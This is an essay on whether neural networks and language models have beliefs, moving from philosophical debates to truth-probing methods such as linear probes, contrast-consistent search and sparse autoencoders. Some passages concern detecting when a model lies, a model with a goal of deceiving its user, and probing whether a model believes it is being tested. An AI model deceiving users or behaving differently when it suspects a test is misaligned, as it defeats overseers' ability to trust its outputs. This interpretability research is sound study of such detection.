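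A person or machine may have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. Suppose the delivery model always tells drivers that the bridge is closed but sends one van in three across it. On Schwitzgebel's account, this is an in-between case of believing. Once an auditor has described what the model does and in which circumstances, there need be no hidden fact that settles whether it believes the bridge is closed.

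Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so a system without consciousness could be a borderline believer at best. *AI Wellbeing* questions this requirement because, if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

Dispositionalism fits well with Boyd's view of a kind as a cluster of properties, provided that some mechanism keeps the dispositions together. Most people who say that a bridge is closed also avoid driving to it, presumably because one thing in them explains both. A language model might have learned to answer questions about roads from one set of examples and to plan routes from a quite different set, and nothing might keep its answers and routes consistent. Then its answers would be poor evidence of which routes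 it would plan, and "believes that the bridge is closed" would not be projectable even within a single model.

### Egan's minimal reading

Egan conceded more to Ramsey and colleagues than Dennett did. She agreed that folk psychology treats beliefs as inner causes of behaviour, and she accepted something like propositional modularity. What she denied is that folk psychology has any commitments about how those inner causes are built. She set out the 1990 argument in four steps:

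1. The network has no functionally discrete, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions.
2. Therefore the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, which implies that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. Therefore, if networks of this sort are the best models of human thinking, folk psychology is false.

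Egan argued that the second step does not follow from the first, because a representation spread over many units can still have effects. To reach the second step, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that distributed representations are by-products that play no causal role in the computation, and they did not try to.

She then granted, for the sake of argument, that the second step is true and the laws of connectionist theory never mention the complex state that represents *p*. She thought the conclusion still would not follow, and compared the case with genetics. Molecular geneticists hold that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. The gene is a complicated arrangement of molecules, and Egan thought it very unlikely that biochemistry has laws about that particular arrangement. Nobody concludes from this that the gene causes nothing. The gene also counts as discrete in genetics because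 it makes its own contribution to the disease, even if its molecules have no single role in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be discrete and causally active in psychology even if the theory of the underlying network has no term for it.

According to Egan, folk psychology consists of generalisations about causes and effects. For example, if someone wants something and believes that a certain action is the only way to get it, then, other things being equal, she will do it. Children can apply such generalisations by the age of six or seven, and Egan knew of no evidence that they have any opinion about whether the causes of behaviour have separate parts. Adults agree about who believes what, even though they disagree or have no idea about what beliefs are made of. In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan similarly observed that we are inclined to count an animal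 as a thinker if it appears to deliberate and choose, without knowing or caring how it does so. When he examined his spontaneous thinking, he found mostly loose associations, which would suit connectionism better than a language of thought.

Egan's view still differs from Dennett's, because she thought the right behaviour was not enough for belief. She imagined a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists are controlling its limbs and speech organs remotely. We could predict what it does from the beliefs it seems to have, but it may have none. A more ordinary case would be a "chatbot" whose replies came from hired typists. Predictable behaviour is therefore strong evidence of belief, but further facts can overturn that evidence.

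She called the missing requirement autonomy, meaning that no outside agent may be manipulating the system's motor and speech organs. She deliberately gave no fuller definition, which makes the requirement hard to apply to language models. For example, researchers can add numbers to a model's activations until it writes about bridges whatever the question. It is unclear whether this gives the model new beliefs or only manipulates its equivalent of speech organs.

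On Egan's reading, "this network believes that *p*" is true if the network has an inner state with the content *p* and that state has the causes and effects folk psychology describes. Believers of *p* could then be a psychological kind even if, as Ramsey and colleagues claimed, the networks that store *p* look like a random assortment to a connectionist. We could expect new members of the kind to draw similar conclusions and act on them, but not to have similar weights or activations.

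### What the eliminativist can answer

The sickle-cell gene is a poor example for Egan's purpose. She wrote in 1995 that nobody had yet described the gene biochemically, but biochemists had traced the disease to one changed amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s, and they later found the single altered letter of DNA responsible. Geneticists can locate the gene exactly and test whether a patient has it. Ramsey and colleagues could not do this for the belief that dogs have fur.

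Two things can share all their physical parts and still differ in what they cause. When two singers hold different notes, all the same air carries both, yet one note may make a wine glass ring while the other has no effect on it. We can separate the notes because air responds to each almost as if the other were absent. A neural network contains steps that do not work like this, such as replacing negative totals with zero, so somebody would have to show that the information it stores can be separated in a similar way.

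An eliminativist can also appeal to the difference between activations and weights. Egan's reply to the second step is convincing for an activation pattern, which clearly affects the output. It is harder to apply to standing beliefs, because a single set of weights stores all of them at once. Egan suggested that the weights and the network's learning history explain its standing beliefs, and that the current activation pattern explains whichever belief is active. But folk psychology allows that the detective, who could have reached his conclusion in two ways, used only one of them. If the same is true of a network, something in the network must make it true. Andy Clark proposed settling such cases by asking what would have happened without the belief, although that is still a question about how the network works.

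This weakens the argument from children's ignorance. Someone who says that the left switch, not the right one, turned on the light doesn't need to know anything about wiring, but an electrician could still prove her wrong. Egan's evidence shows that ordinary people have no opinions about cognitive architecture, but their claims about which belief caused an action may still imply something about it.

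Bogdan thought that eliminativists face a dilemma. If folk psychology requires only that some architecture implements our beliefs, connectionism cannot refute it. If eliminativists read a stronger requirement into it, they misrepresent folk psychology. The detective's case suggests a requirement between these two, that a network in which a belief is at work must differ in some way from one in which the same belief is idle, even if each belief does not have a separate part.

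### Whether "belief" refers to anything

Even if folk psychology is badly wrong, an eliminativist needs a premise about how words refer before concluding that there are no beliefs. Stich pointed out that eliminativists rarely state this premise. They often write as if a theoretical term refers only to things that fit nearly everything the theory says about them. Applied strictly, this rule would imply that far too many things don't exist, since every current theory probably contains some mistakes.

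Lycan's more lenient view came from Hilary Putnam's account of words like "water" and "tiger". People used "water" for the stuff in rivers long before anyone knew its chemistry, and the word referred to that stuff even when they were wrong about it. Lycan thought that "belief" similarly "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped".

On this view, people easily count as having beliefs, but machines might not. If "belief" refers to whatever kind human beliefs belong to, a state in a network could behave very much like a belief without being one, just as iron pyrites can pass for gold. Lycan also expected believers to be sentient, which would rule out a language model that feels nothing. *AI Wellbeing* notes a similar result for psychofunctionalism, which defines each mental state by its role in a scientific theory of human thinking. A psychofunctionalist may deny that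 even agents that store their memories in English have beliefs, because those agents are built so differently from us.

Stich's doubt that this dispute has an answer rests on how philosophers test theories of reference, which is by comparing them with intuitions about cases. Suppose a man in biblical times really did survive for three days inside a great fish, but the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about somebody else. Most of us would say "Jonah" refers to the man the tales were about, which counts in favour of theories like Putnam's. Stich thought that such intuitions express an unspoken folk theory of reference, which may not cover cases far from everyday life. He suggested taking a theory one accepts, imagining that its claims turn out to be false one after another, and asking at each stage whether its central term still refers to anything. He reported that most people who tried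 this often had no clear intuitions once they imagined the theory to be seriously mistaken.

This was why he thought eliminativism is probably neither true nor false. He admitted that his reasoning rested on an empirical claim he did not have the data to establish.

Stich had a second argument in case the first failed. The history that connects the name "Rebecca" with his daughter is very different from those that connect "water" with water and "quark" with quarks. He argued that we call all three connections "reference" only because intuition groups them together. A slightly different grouping would give another relation, reference*, and "believes that *p*" might refer* to many people while referring to nobody. He saw no reason to care about one relation more than the other. He still thought it worth finding out how much of folk psychology a better science would reject.

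### Language models as candidate believers

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the problem into whether language models have inner representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is quite strong. They argue that language models meet five conditions for representation drawn from rival philosophical theories. The inner states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does and support recognisable reasoning. Their structure must mirror what they represent, and they must have come about through a process of selection.

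Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, with the probes computing the board from them. So the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. In another test, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model played those games just as well as the others.

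These results are good evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but weaker evidence that it has beliefs. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one coherent model of the game. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that it tries out future moves to find a way to win. The network has something like a map of the board, but it is unclear whether it uses the map to pursue any goal.

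Dispositions to act are easier to see in coding agents, which break a task into steps, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless call the evidence inconclusive, because the user supplies the agent's goals, and training and instructions may pull its behaviour in different directions. They also object that current agents start every session with no memory of the last. But *AI Wellbeing* describes an agent in a simulated town that kept a running record of its experiences. It invited the other residents to a Valentine's Day party and asked what they would like to do there.

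Grace Helton has argued that believing something requires being able to give it up in the face of strong evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, which seems to rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can revise what it represents during a conversation. If the manager types that the bridge has reopened, the delivery model can go back to using it. They suggest that a model might therefore have occurrent beliefs without standing ones. Oddly, the model could then believe what it has just read about a bridge, while the information about Paris stored in its weights would not count as a belief.

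Interpretationists require less. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state the view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They turn to this view because language models can apparently invent names for new things, such as the parts of a picture made out of typed characters. It is hard to explain how a new name could mean anything if a model's words only inherit their meanings from human texts, but not if the model can intend the name to refer to something. They stress that having attitudes in this sense requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, and that very simple creatures could have them. An auditor who ascribes a belief in this sense has therefore said very little about how the model works.

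Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever observe that language models answer questions, and argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can do so. On their view, whatever justifies us in saying that a model answers a question also justifies us in saying that it has beliefs and intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, claim that a model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions. They argue that it cannot plausibly have them, and conclude that the outputs mean nothing. Both sides connect meaningful speech with intentions, but they disagree about whether it is more obvious that models speak meaningfully or that they lack intentions. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains why it is tempting to ask whether models have beliefs and intentions. If a person produced the same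 replies, we would assume that she wanted to be cooperative and believed that her words expressed a cooperative answer.

Other sceptics regard all such talk as a category mistake, or at best as a fiction that makes conversation easier. They often argue that a language model only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this argument the redescription fallacy. Developers train a model to predict text, and usually train it further for other purposes, but the training objective does not fully describe what the trained model does. Similarly, natural selection favours reproduction, but it has produced animals that can do arithmetic.

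Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raise a more specific doubt by arguing that none of the three main ways of measuring a model's confidence is reliable. A researcher can ask the model how sure it is, but its answer depends partly on chance. She can repeat the question and count how often the answers agree, but the rate of agreement depends on settings she has chosen, such as how much randomness to allow. Or she can read off the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, but these are probabilities of words, not propositions. A model might divide its probability between "closed" and "shut" even though both would express the same belief about the bridge.

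David Chalmers proposes looking for "generalised" propositional attitudes, states that share some but not all features of human belief or desire. Researchers could then study what models represent and how they use it without first settling whether models have minds. They would still need to decide which features matter, and Herrmann and Levinstein have suggested criteria for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires a model to somehow mark the sentences it takes to be true and use that mark in choosing what to write.

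## Reading truth and falsehood from a network's activations

Since about 2022, interpretability researchers have searched language models' activations for a mark that distinguishes the sentences a model takes to be true. Such a mark would resemble the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues admitted could undermine their argument. Researchers mostly look for directions in activation space, because single units seldom have one meaning.

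### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some units respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. For example, one unit in an image classifier responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, so we can't tell from its activation which of them is in the picture. Many researchers explain such units by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as being about bridges or being written in French.

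Two units could represent three features. For example, dogs could have the direction (1, 0), cats (−0.5, 0.87) and fish (−0.5, −0.87), all 120 degrees apart. Multiplying the two activations by the matching numbers in a feature's direction and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If the input is only about dogs, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for dogs and −0.5 for cats and for fish. Replacing negative readings with zero gives the right answer. If the input is about dogs and cats, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for dogs and cats are each 0.5 when they should be 1. So three features can share two units without much harm if they seldom occur together. Most topics are absent from most sentences, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions at nearly right angles than it has dimensions.

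A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to recover these directions. From an activation vector *a* it computes a much longer list of feature strengths *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild *a* as a sum of directions, *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths so as to minimise

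‖*a* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ)‖² + λ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Because each input must be reconstructed from a few features, each direction tends to correspond to something that recurs across inputs. A researcher then labels a feature by collecting the passages on which it is strongest and deciding what they have in common. The label is therefore her interpretation, and a second autoencoder trained on the same activations may divide them into different features.

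### From a concept to a belief

Suppose an autoencoder finds a bridge feature in the delivery model. It may be active when the manager types that the bridge is closed, when a driver asks whether it is closed, and when somebody denies that it is. The concept of a bridge is neither true nor false, so a state that represents only that concept can't be a belief. A feature for the whole proposition that the bridge is closed would have the right sort of content for a belief, but it might still be active when the proposition appears in a question or a story.

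*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief from states such as imagining by the standard of correctness that applies to belief. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed is mistaken if it is open, but someone who only imagines that it is closed is not. The paper grants that models have representational states, but says it is too simple to argue that they must have beliefs because they know things, such as the capital of France.

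Researchers need to find a state that varies with whether the network takes a statement to be true, whatever the statement is about. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes this state as an internal tag. The model would tag a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and use the tag along with other information to determine its output.

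### How a linear probe works

To look for such a tag, a researcher collects statements she can confidently label true or false. She runs each one through the language model without changing its weights and saves the residual stream vector at one layer and one token. She usually chooses the last token because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The earth is round", for example, the word "round" cannot affect the vector at "The".

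Each statement has now become a vector *a* with a label. A linear probe turns the vector into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

The researcher adjusts the probe's weights *w* and bias *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Then she tests it on statements she kept out of training. Suppose there were only two activations, and training gave weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) would have a total of 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and *p* would be 0.88. A statement with activations (0, 1.5) would have a total of −2, and *p* would be 0.12. The weights define the truth direction, because moving the activations along (2, −1) raises *p*, while moving them at right angles to it leaves *p* unchanged.

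Researchers keep the probe linear because a probe with several layers could combine information about a statement and work out an answer that the language model had never computed. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the model's activations. That sum might still reflect clues such as the statement's length or the words in it, so the probe's score means little without a comparison.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) trained probes on activations to separate coherent from noncoherent statements, and carefully compared them with classifiers that had no access to the activations. These classifiers used the number of tokens, the words, or the strings of characters, and reached accuracies of 0.54, 0.49 and 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper also kept every version of a statement in the same group, so that no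 probe was tested on a statement after training on another version of it.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who used a linear classifier and some additional processing steps to identify true and false statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model with 32 layers. Middle layers were the most informative, which suggests that the model distinguishes true from false statements well before it computes its next word.

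### Azaria and Mitchell's probes, and what negation did to them

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023), was an influential early study of this kind. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe its design and report an attempt to reproduce it in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Azaria and Mitchell wrote or generated 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. About half were true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and half false, such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They trained probes on the activations of Facebook's OPT-6.7b model. The probes were small four-layer networks rather than linear classifiers. Each was trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed merely by learning which statements about, say, animals are true.

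Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers, and added a large set of statements about capital cities. They took activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 and kept the best of ten probes for each subject and layer. Accuracy on the unseen subject ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals, though the capitals overlapped heavily with the cities in the training data.

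Then they inserted "not" into some of the statements. The original sets contained hardly any negations. A probe that detected the model's representation of truth should have classified "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" about as accurately as "The earth orbits the sun". To help the probes in some tests, they trained them on the unnegated versions of the test statements and on 550 negated statements about companies (or on negated scientific facts, when the test statements were about companies).

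| Test statements | Negations in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | no | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated scientific facts | no | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated scientific facts | yes | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | no | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | no | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies | yes | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

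Five of the six probes trained without negations did worse than a coin toss on the negated facts. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored under 20%, because it would have misjudged the negation of every statement it had judged correctly. These five scored between that and chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in unnegated sentences but not in others.

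The model might instead represent the truth of negated statements along a different direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark 2023) found signs of this for positive and negative statements about cities. The choice of layers may also have hurt the probes. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, reasonably assuming that a model processes grammar before truth, but Bürger's best results came from much earlier layers. A commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper that they posted online, reported that the best layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the 22nd of 80. Model size may matter too. In the discussion of another post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a researcher who worked on *The Geometry of Truth* reported that truth probes seemed to generalise better in larger LLaMA-2 models. The experiment on LLaMA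 30b is therefore good evidence that a high score on unseen subjects doesn't show that a probe has found truth, but weak evidence that models don't represent truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labels can only learn from questions that people have already answered. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Few other features of a sentence behave this way, so a direction in the activations that does might be the truth direction.

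The researcher first turns each question into a contrast pair. From "Is the earth flat?" she might make *x*⁺, "The earth is flat", and *x*⁻, "The earth is not flat". She runs both through the model and saves their activations. Next she normalises the two groups separately, by subtracting the average of all the *x*⁺ activations from each of them, doing the same for the *x*⁻ group, and dividing by the spread. This is meant to remove any trace of which sentence contains the "not". Finally she trains a probe *p* to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

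[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, stops the probe from giving every sentence a probability of 0.5, which would be consistent but wouldn't distinguish true sentences from false ones.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
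|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The loss is the same for 0.9 and 0.2 as for 0.2 and 0.9. CCS can therefore sort sentences into two groups but can't identify which group is true, so somebody has to decide that afterwards. Its accuracy can't fall below 50%, because one can always swap the verdicts. The last two rows show that the probe gets a lower loss by reporting 0.99 than 0.6, however unsure the language model is. At best, CCS shows which of two answers the model favours, and its numbers don't measure the model's confidence.

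Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Its answers were on average 4% more accurate than those the models gave when asked directly. They stayed accurate even when the prompt led the models to produce wrong answers, which is why the method interested people who wanted to detect lying. However, Levinstein and Herrmann point out that accuracy was 84.8% on UnifiedQA but only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

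When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, using the facts and companies datasets and their negations, the probes achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. Linear probes did no better than more complex ones. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, the complex probes gave the unnegated sentences an average of 0.968 and the negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each group was true. A probe that gives every *x*⁺ a 1 and every *x*⁻ a 0 has a loss of exactly zero, and the normalisation had not prevented the probes from learning to do nearly that.

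Better normalisation would not entirely remove the difficulty. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS tries to remove the most prominent difference between the two sentences, which is grammatical, and assumes that the next most prominent one is what the model knows. But if the statements are film reviews, for instance, the next difference might instead be whether someone mentioned in the review liked the film.

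### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann think both methods have a deeper problem than negation. A probe trained on labels learns to predict the labels, and people can only label statements whose truth is settled. The training data therefore can't include "We are morally responsible for our choices" or a disputed claim about the minimum wage. Among the statements that remain, truth coincides almost perfectly with being easy to verify online, being accepted by scientists and being believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would still do very well in the tests. An auditor would discover the mistake only when she used the probe on a question where that property and truth differ, and those are the questions she wanted it for.

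CCS has the same problem even though it uses no labels. Let *P* be any property of sentences, such as being commonly believed. Either *x* is true and has *P*, or *x* is false or lacks *P*, so the probabilities of these two cases always add up to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the consistency requirement as well as a probe for truth. Checking more of the laws of probability would exclude some properties but leave many others.

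*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models long sequences from random processes with hidden states. It uses "belief state" in a technical sense, to mean the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the sequence so far. Linear probes could read these probabilities from the residual stream. But a model might only be tracking the probabilities of the next token. In one of the processes, each set of probabilities is a linear function of the other, so no linear probe could tell them apart. The researchers therefore checked whether the activations contain more information about the hidden states than next-token predictions could explain.

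For truth, the best available remedy is probably to choose statements for which the rival interpretations of a probe predict different readings. Many people wrongly believe that bats are blind, and a well-informed model should mark that statement as false. A probe that does the same isn't merely tracking popular opinion, but it may still be tracking scientific opinion. It is hard to see how anyone could build a labelled test that separates truth from the best opinion of the people who write the labels. A probe might also track a process within the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues claim in the title of a paper, cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. If that is right, a probe might give the same reading to a correct answer and to a fluent mistake that the model produced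 in the same way.

Even a probe that tracks truth perfectly might not identify what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who gets all her stock market ideas from an uncle who is reliably wrong. She reverses whatever he says and does very well. Her forecasts depend entirely on what he tells her, but they are not his beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe is trained to give correct answers, and it may extract them from information that the model uses differently or not at all.

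### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements that would exclude such cases: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to a degree, and the more fully it does so, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Although many theories of belief don't require inner representations, Herrmann and Levinstein looked for them because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals and, at the time, had little behaviour to study apart from text. Coding agents now provide much more behaviour to study.

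Accuracy means that the probe's readings should mostly be right on questions the model ought to know the answer to. If a model's success has nothing to do with having true beliefs, there is little point in ascribing beliefs to it. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, because someone who controls a model's training data could give it beliefs that are false but well supported by that data. They rejected this because it is much harder to test, so they chose accuracy partly for convenience.

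A coherent model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. The reading should be the same for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method for reading beliefs must also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". No person is perfectly coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect models to be. But if rewording a sentence reverses the reading, we can't say what the model believes.

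Uniformity requires that the same probe work for cities, numbers and people. An auditor could then use it on subjects where she doesn't know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic and expect the standard to shift as methods improve. They allow that a model could keep track of truth in a piecemeal way and so have beliefs in some sense. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because a model has to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B". A method that probed the right place for each sentence could be uniform without using a single direction. So a failure of uniformity counts against the probe at least as much as against the claim that the model has beliefs. People would still have beliefs about numbers and cities if their brains coded the two in different ways.

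The criterion of use requires a model to rely on a representation when it works out what to say, as a believer relies on a belief. A researcher can test this by shifting the model's activations along the truth direction and seeing what changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence of use. This is harder than testing a representation of grammar, where anyone can say which verb should follow a plural noun, because the way a false belief changes behaviour depends on the believer's goals. A model with the goal of deceiving its user needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

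Herrmann and Levinstein's list resembles three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding had proposed for representations of grammar: a state must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein add coherence and uniformity. They don't list misrepresentation separately, since anything that can tag sentences as true can tag a false one as true.

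A representation could meet all four criteria and still track a property other than truth. "Accepted by scientists", for example, matches truth on settled questions, is roughly coherent, and applies equally to claims about cities and numbers. Using it could also help a network predict what people write. The criteria are better at excluding accidental features, such as the presence of "not", because there is no reason to expect these to affect what a model says about umbrellas.

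### A test of the four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the criteria to the kind of models behind current chatbots. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

The large models did well on accuracy, which Mendozza and Søgaard describe as strong sensitivity to truth. They also passed the test of use, since shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. This answers the worry that truth might be readable in the activations without the models using it. It is less clear that the directions play the role of belief. An intervention that made a model more inclined to answer "yes" would also reliably change its behaviour, without affecting what it took to be true. The umbrella example is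 more demanding because the altered belief is never the answer to the question and has to combine with a goal to change the recommendation.

On uniformity, they found that probes trained on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. This is more encouraging than the earlier experiments, and it fits the idea that some of those failures were due to narrow training data. But training a probe on many subjects at once will find a direction that works for all of them, if there is one. Finding such a direction is informative about the model, but an auditor can't infer from it that the direction will also work for a subject missing from the training data, such as the model's own situation.

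Coherence was the weak point, and only moderate across the models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it partly by moving probes from one dataset to another and partly with calibrated probes. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements to which it gives 0.8 are true. Without calibration, when two readings that should add up to 1 don't, nobody can tell whether they really conflict or the probe is exaggerating. But calibration compares the probe's readings with the facts, not with the model's own confidence, so a perfectly calibrated probe could still misrepresent that confidence. Moderate coherence might therefore mean that the models' beliefs are somewhat inconsistent, as people's are, or that the probes measure something only loosely related to belief.

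The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories. They mention minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by a few basic causal roles without requiring the rest of human psychology. The evidence doesn't show whether models meet the further requirements of other theories, such as the dispositions to conscious experience in Schwitzgebel's.

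### Occurrent and standing belief

Activations are temporary, so a probe can reveal at most an occurrent belief. Even so, a truth direction could give the proposal that beliefs are activation patterns something it lacked, a way to separate the patterns for sentences the network takes to be true from the rest.

Network A also had a truth direction. Its output unit is in effect an accurate linear probe on the hidden activations, and the network used the probe's reading as its answer. Ramsey and colleagues knew this but still found no separate belief that dogs have fur, because they were asking how the network stored the information between sentences. Finding a truth direction in a language model doesn't answer that question either. It shows that the weights will produce a "true" state when the model processes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France." This is a disposition of the kind Block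 and Jackson proposed to identify with standing belief, and the same weights underlie many other dispositions.

A researcher reading a network's activations cannot tell whether the network had stored a fact or worked it out on the spot, as people do with their tacit beliefs.

All these methods also begin by showing the model a sentence. That is harmless when the sentence is about Paris, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model believes it is being tested can't simply insert "This is a test" into the conversation, since the sentence might create that belief. She would have to train a probe on both test and non-test conversations, then read its output while the model works on its task. Such a probe might succeed just by detecting features that tests tend to have, whether or not the model concludes from them that it is being tested.

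## Whether a network's belief holds across wordings, conversations and roles

A probe reads a network's activations while it processes one sentence, but beliefs usually last longer than that. If the shop manager believes that the bridge is closed, she will still believe it when a driver misspells the bridge's name, and after an hour of talking about something else. The uniformity criterion concerns whether one probe works for many subjects. An auditor also needs to know whether a model treats a single proposition the same way when the wording, the conversation or its role changes.

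### Changes of wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took statements from four sets of questions, including Azaria and Mitchell's, and changed the wording while trying to keep the meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated some statements, which reverses their truth value.

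They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives the text's tokens low probabilities. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives them probabilities *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(log *P*₁ + … + log *P*ₙ)/*N*). A model that gave every token a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, as if each token were one of ten equally likely options.

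Earlier researchers had mostly trained a probe on ordinary sentences and tested it on altered ones, so a failure could have been due to the probe. Haller and colleagues instead trained new probes on each altered version, more than 2,000 probes in all. If a probe trained on the altered sentences still can't separate true from false, the information is hard to read from the activations. They scored each probe by the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also asked the models directly and compared the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false".

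On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 by all three methods (linear probe, non-linear probe and direct question). Scores fell as the text became more unusual, and fastest for the direct question. Translation barely raised perplexity but sharply lowered the non-linear probe's score. On a set of exam-style questions, scores fell about as steeply for the questions the model had answered correctly as for the whole set. The non-linear probe's scores fell most steeply on the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

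Negation was the exception, because a non-linear probe trained on negated statements separated true from false ones as well as probes did for the original statements. This suggests that the earlier failures with "not" came largely from the probes, as Levinstein and Herrmann themselves thought, and that the models distinguish true negations from false ones.

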